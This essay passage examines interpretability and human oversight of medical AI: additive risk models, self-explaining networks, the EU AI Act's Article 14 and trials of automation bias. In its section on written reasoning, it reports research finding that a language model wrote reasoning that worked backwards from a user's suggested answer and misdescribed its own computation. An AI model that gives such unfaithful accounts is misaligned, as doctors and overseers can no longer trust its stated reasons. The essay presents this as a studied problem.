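risk score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of features

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, such as risk plotted against age. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the total score to a probability. Suppose a patient's score without the asthma term is −2.2, which gives a 10 per cent risk of death. If the model has learned −0.5 for asthma, it predicts a 6 per cent risk for the same patient with asthma. If a doctor changes the term to +0.5, the prediction rises to 15 per cent.

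The model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues mention that the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them at about 0.86, roughly level with the readable model. The networks' much larger lead was on a different dataset.

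The curves also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. Researchers on the original project missed both effects even though they had readable models too, so people still need to check a readable model carefully.

The data contained many patients with asthma, so they were familiar inputs. But it lacked patients with asthma whom doctors had sent home, and those cases mattered for the decision. A doctor can see that the asthma term should be positive, but finding the right size requires medical knowledge or new data.

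### Images, language and very long models

Readability is harder to define for larger problems. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Their model matched the best black box they tried, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by their effect on each patient, since often fewer than 100 matter. That is still far more than the five to nine things Rudin thinks people can hold in mind at once.

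Elton's main objection concerns images and language, where the best systems are neural networks. Rudin agrees that a short list of pixels would explain nothing, and proposes building readable steps into the network instead. In one design, "This looks like that", the network selects parts of its training images as prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to choose the species. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

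The network uses the prototypes in its calculation, so the explanation does not come from a separate model. But it still measures similarity with thousands of learned values. A person can see that the network matched two patches, but not whether it matched them by shape, colour or a trace left by the camera. This design was among those that did not help people predict a model's behaviour in the experiment Elton cites.

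*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) describes several newer designs. A concept bottleneck makes a network compute features that people recognise before it gives an answer. A neural additive model uses small networks to draw curves like Caruana's. Prototypes can also be real patients, so a doctor could open the record of the earlier case. Bektaş and Gönen accept that the simplest scoring systems may lose accuracy on complex data. Concept bottlenecks are especially difficult to apply to language, because nobody can list in advance all the concepts an answer might depend on.

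### Elton's self-explaining network

Elton bases the idea of self-explaining networks on the way people trust one another. A doctor can't inspect a colleague's brain, but will accept the colleague's reasons if they seem honest and seem to reflect how the colleague decided. A self-explaining network would output a decision and an explanation, with an uncertainty for each.

Elton's example is the lung nodule, a small spot on a scan that may be cancer. In one dataset, doctors labelled nodules as cancerous or not and scored visual attributes such as roundness and spiculation (spikes around the edge) from 1 to 5. Two research groups trained networks to produce both the diagnosis and the scores. Each network computes a shared set of inner values, which feed separate branches for the two outputs. Both groups presented the scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objected that neither had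 shown any connection between the scores and the diagnosis, since the diagnosis might depend on inner values that have nothing to do with the scores.

To measure the connection, Elton proposed a relatedness score for each attribute A:

R(A) = MI(L₁, D) × MI(L₁, A) + MI(L₂, D) × MI(L₂, A) + …

D is the diagnosis, and L₁, L₂ and so on are the shared inner units. MI stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

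MI(X, Y) = the sum, over all values x and y, of p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

It is zero when the quantities are independent. If both are 0 or 1 equally often and always agree, it is 1 bit.

Suppose a network has two shared units. Unit 1 is on when a nodule is spiky, and unit 2 is on when it is large. The diagnosis branch uses only unit 2 and classifies every large nodule as cancerous. The explanation branch uses only unit 1 and outputs whether the nodule is spiky. In the hospital's data, half the nodules are large and spiky and the rest are small and smooth. The two units are therefore always on or off together, and every mutual information in the formula is 1 bit. The score for spikiness is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, the highest possible with two on-off units, although the diagnosis branch did not use spikiness.

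If half of another hospital's nodules are large and half are spiky, with no link between size and spikiness, the same network's score is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The score was high at the first hospital because size and spikiness were correlated there.

A low score can also mislead. If the two units are independent and the network diagnoses cancer only when exactly one of them is on, neither unit by itself gives any information about the diagnosis. The score is then zero for every attribute, although the two units together determine the diagnosis.

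Elton notes that the score measures association across the data, not the flow of information inside the network. He also suggests training a second model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If that model is less accurate than the network, the network must be using something besides the attributes. But in the first hospital's data, spikiness predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so this check would not reveal a problem. An engineer could learn more by switching off unit 1 and seeing that the diagnosis stays the same. Nanda and colleagues tested their account of modular addition this way.

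### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which resembles Elton's proposal. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's account of its own output a self-explanation, and defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model computes.

Written reasoning has an advantage over a separate explanation branch because its steps can affect the answer, as the model uses its earlier words to produce later ones. The arithmetic tests described earlier suggest that the steps do affect it, since models did far better when they wrote out intermediate steps.

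But a model's written reasoning can improve its answer without accurately describing how it reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it adds, also gave it a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by five, and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8. They traced its computation and found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing 0.8 because 0.8 times five is 4.

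If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, a model could construct reasons for it in the same way. The written steps would look like ordinary reasoning, and the doctor couldn't see the problem without tracing the model's inner values. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old, small model, and a few traced examples don't establish how often current models do this.

### Testing without explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, call for rigorous internal and external validation instead of reliance on explanations of individual decisions. They accept that explanations can describe a model's general behaviour. According to *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), Ghassemi and colleagues object that a doctor usually can't judge whether an explanation of one patient's result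 is sensible and has to fall back on intuition.

Medicine already uses treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that doctors tend to read explanations as causes, and may reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know.

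Defenders of validation interpret the asthma example differently from Caruana. The networks correctly predicted who would die under normal care, which includes intensive care for people with asthma. The mistake was to use that prediction to decide who needed the care. On this view, the project needed to test the model on the decision it would support, and nobody had to read its rules. But such a test could have sent people with asthma home, while reading the rule exposed the danger before any patient was at risk.

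Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because complex equipment can fail in ways its users must recognise. A network may also become less reliable when its input data change, as the chest X-ray networks did. The researchers add that trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and go out of date. Explanations can save some of the effort of running trials, because developers discard most models before any trial after finding them clinically implausible.

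The main objection to testing without explanation is that test results apply only to conditions like those tested. If a system makes no serious errors on 3,000 patients, one can be 95 per cent confident that its serious error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 for similar patients. The result sets no limit on the error rate for kinds of patient not included in the test.

Many developers don't test even this much. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4 per cent of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation. This doesn't count against the proposal itself, since these developers aren't following it, but a hospital can't rely on testing if developers haven't done it.

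### Monitoring after approval

Supporters of validation can reply that testing should continue while hospitals use the system. A hospital would compare the system's answers with confirmed diagnoses, check results for different groups of patients and stop using it if accuracy fell. Explanations could still help, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which discusses a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

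In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as devices and does not require it to be interpretable. By 2021, a substantial share of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved were black boxes, according to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Most AI devices reach the market because the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. This often doesn't require a clinical trial, which weakens the comparison with drugs.

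After approval, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The company can then update its model within agreed limits without a new application, which makes it easier to correct the model when a hospital's patients or equipment change. Injury reports are a poor way to discover that a model needs correcting, though, because a missed diagnosis goes unreported until someone notices it.

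Overall accuracy can also hide failures in a small group. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have an unusual condition, and the system is wrong about all of them. Those errors raise the overall error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. Treatment can distort the results too. If doctors save the patients that a system marks as high-risk, the system will seem to have exaggerated the danger. Retraining it on those outcomes could recreate the asthma rule.

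### A patient outside the training data

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. The hospital that trained its heart-attack model on patients aged 25 to 60 would face both difficulties with an 80-year-old patient.

With Caruana's kind of model, the doctor could see that the age curve had no data beyond 60. Caruana and colleagues found a similar gap in their pneumonia data, where the heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120. No patient had a recorded value in that range, apparently because the hospitals had entered normal rates as zero. But a readable model can still produce a number where it has no data. Separate curves also wouldn't reveal a problem with the 27-year-old with high blood pressure, whose age and blood pressure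 are each within range.

Rudin's three rules would give even less warning, because they classify any case that meets none of their conditions as "no arrest", however unusual it is.

In Elton's design, the explanation branch and the decision branch learn from the same patients' data, so both have to extrapolate to the 80-year-old. Their outputs could match and both be wrong. The design relies on its uncertainty estimates and warning light to prevent this, but these are better at detecting an unusual age than at detecting that the network has learned a shortcut.

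Validation gives no estimate of the error for an 80-year-old, but the hospital could restrict the model to patients aged 25 to 60, much as a drug's label limits who should take it. An age check would then send the 80-year-old to a doctor. The hospital could not write a limit for a new contrast dye that nobody had thought to record, and monitoring would reveal the problem only after some patients had received wrong answers.

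## The European rule on human oversight and experiments with overseers

European law relies on people to deal with what an AI system can't handle. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee every "high-risk" AI system while it is in use. Many medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk.

### What Article 14 requires

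The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the system to have suitable controls and displays so that people can oversee it effectively. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

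Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of their own possible automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- (c) interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
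- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

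Article 14 doesn't require an interpretable model, and a heat map could count as one of the tools in point (c). Point (b) requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require evidence that they resist it. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

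Points (a) and (d) assume that a person can recognise when the system is outside its competence. People, like out-of-distribution detectors, are far more likely to notice an X-ray with black and white reversed than a network's reliance on a shortcut. A stop button doesn't help if the overseer sees no reason to press it or isn't watching, as happened with the operator in Tempe.

### Medical devices, vehicles and dates

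No high-risk system has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but a 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | How Article 14 applies | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
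| AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment | Directly, though the Commission may limit some duties | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars | Only through vehicle law | None fixed for the oversight rule |

Medical devices come under Section A of the Act's Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. The amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit duties, including those in Article 14, because medical-device law already gives equal or better protection.

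Section B covers vehicles, including cars and the two- and three-wheeled vehicles listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). Most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to these products. Under the amendment, vehicle laws are expected to adopt matching requirements "in due course". The Act also amends the EU's regulations on approving cars, which are listed in its full title (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). When the Commission writes certain detailed rules for AI safety components in cars, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. These provisions leave open who would oversee a car with no driver, and how.

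A company that lawfully sells a chest X-ray network before August 2028 can generally keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting Article 14. This exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design, but not if the network moves to a hospital with very different patients, even if it becomes less accurate there. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

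### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice when a system is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

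| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system's suggestions for the last 40 mammograms were right 70 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation from the table, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62 per cent of those mammograms and the very experienced on about 71 per cent. The inexperienced group would therefore have done better by copying every suggestion, and the very experienced group did only slightly better than the system they were checking.

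*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the field, notes that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that no patient depended on these readings. The figures also don't show how the same radiologists would have done without suggestions. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

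Experience gave better protection in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which raised false alarms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

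A system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This matters for unfamiliar inputs because the system may not mark a tumour that looks unlike those in its training data, which gives the overseer no suggestion to question.

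Doctors follow bad advice from people as well as from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

### Explanations shown with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

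Each clinician was meant to assess two patients without AI, then six with it. The researchers used a reasonably accurate model for three of the six and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One such biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

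Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw the biased predictions erred mostly by diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. With the biased models, the heat maps brought a gain of about 2.3 points, which could have been chance. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The trial was also an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients.

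Even so, the conditions favoured the kind of oversight that point (c) of Article 14 describes. The clinicians had an interpretation tool, and it showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. They still did worse than they had without the model. A heat map for a subtler shortcut, such as a trace left by a scanner, would be harder to interpret.

Explanations also added little when the AI was helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

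Training doesn't fully protect doctors either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six cases with a language model available. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

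### Trials in which people and AI did well together

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. AI-supported screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, and standard reading caught 73.8 per cent. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

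Screening with AI could have found more tumours overall while missing more of the dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI was much larger than the experiments on wrong suggestions and took place in real clinics. It shows that adding AI to a screening programme can help radiologists. But it only compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. That would also require results for the AI alone.

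One trial compared doctors using the language model GPT-4 with GPT-4 alone, and the model did better alone. Researchers gave 50 doctors complex written cases and allowed half of them to use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with the model and 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors using GPT-4 may have written poor prompts or rejected correct advice, but the trial didn't test why they scored lower than the model. GPT-4 is now old, and a stronger model would leave doctors fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to override by mistake.

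Sánchez suggests that oversight works best when an answer is easy to check. A radiologist can quickly look at a marked spot on a mammogram, but checking a diagnosis in a complicated case takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. The idea fits the earlier contrast between mathematical proofs and chest X-rays, but it is still a hypothesis because none of the trials tested it directly.

### Working without the system

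Point (d) of Article 14 requires that overseers can decide not to use the system. That protects patients only if they can still do the job without it. Researchers have studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

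The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients or something else may have differed between the two periods. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they were surprised to find a larger fall in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could have contributed to that pattern, because centres with unusually high rates in one period often have more ordinary rates in the next. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

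A newer trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
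|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. But by a rough calculation, the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The trial also left out growths under 5 millimetres, which the Polish study could include. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether using AI weakens doctors' skills, and neither tested whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

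### Counting the overseer's own mistakes

An overseer can correct a system's errors but can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose a system errs in 1 of 200 cases, and an overseer corrects 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the system alone makes 50 errors. The overseer corrects 20 and leaves 30, but also overrides 199 of the 9,950 correct answers. The total is then 229 errors, more than four times as many as without the overseer.

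Oversight could still be worthwhile, because some mistakes do more harm than others. The overseer makes about ten wrong overrides for every error corrected. If the corrected errors are missed cancers and each wrong override only leads to an extra test, oversight does more good than harm when a missed cancer is more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary test.

The result is different for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the system errs on 30 per cent of 1,000 such cases, which is 300 errors. The same overseer corrects 120, leaves 180 and wrongly overrides 14 of the 700 correct answers. The total falls to 194. In general, if e is the system's error rate, this overseer reduces the number of errors when

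0.40 × e > 0.02 × (1 − e)

which means when e is above about 4.8 per cent.

This assumes that the overseer still catches 40 per cent of errors on unfamiliar inputs. In the mammography experiment, only the very experienced radiologists rated more than 40 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. If the overseer caught only 5 per cent, they would correct 15 of the 300 errors and add 14 new ones.

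Sending the overseer only the unfamiliar cases seems better. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, with an error rate of 30 per cent, and the other 9,900 have an error rate of 0.5 per cent. The detector in the last row, taken from the earlier example, flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar cases and 5 per cent of familiar ones.

| Cases the overseer reviews | Total errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
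| None | 80 |
| All | 246 |
| Only the 100 unfamiliar ones | 69 |
| Only those the detector flags | 79 |

The detector's false alarms remove nearly all the benefit because they send 495 familiar cases to the overseer, who introduces more errors in those cases than they correct. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its system errs, how often its detector raises false alarms, and how often its doctors wrongly override the system. The same applied to the Thai clinics and Waymo, which also passed doubtful cases to people.

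### Does the rule make unsafe systems acceptable?

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. He reasoned that a person's involvement makes an algorithm look safe without fixing its flaws, and can shift blame to that person. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

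As Green fears, a hospital could use Article 14 to justify installing a chest X-ray network that does badly on outside patients, by pointing out that a radiologist approves every result. The experiments suggest that the radiologist would miss many of the network's errors. But radiologists using AI outperformed the standard method in MASAI, so an Effective Altruism Forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes too far in saying there is "no evidence that it actually works".

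A defender of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of its requirements. High-risk systems must also meet rules on training data, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 is meant especially for risks that remain despite those rules. The hospital's network might fail those other requirements regardless of what the radiologist does. Removing the overseer would also leave nobody to catch even obvious failures, such as a reversed image.

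This reply answers the charge that the Act lets oversight replace a sound system, but not Green's demand for evidence. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", but it doesn't require a test with real overseers. A provider could run such a test by giving radiologists a set of cases in which the system is sometimes wrong, including images from unfamiliar scanners and patients, and measuring how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they override. Dratsch and colleagues found a serious problem with only 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, although a test for approval would need a more realistic error rate and therefore many more cases.
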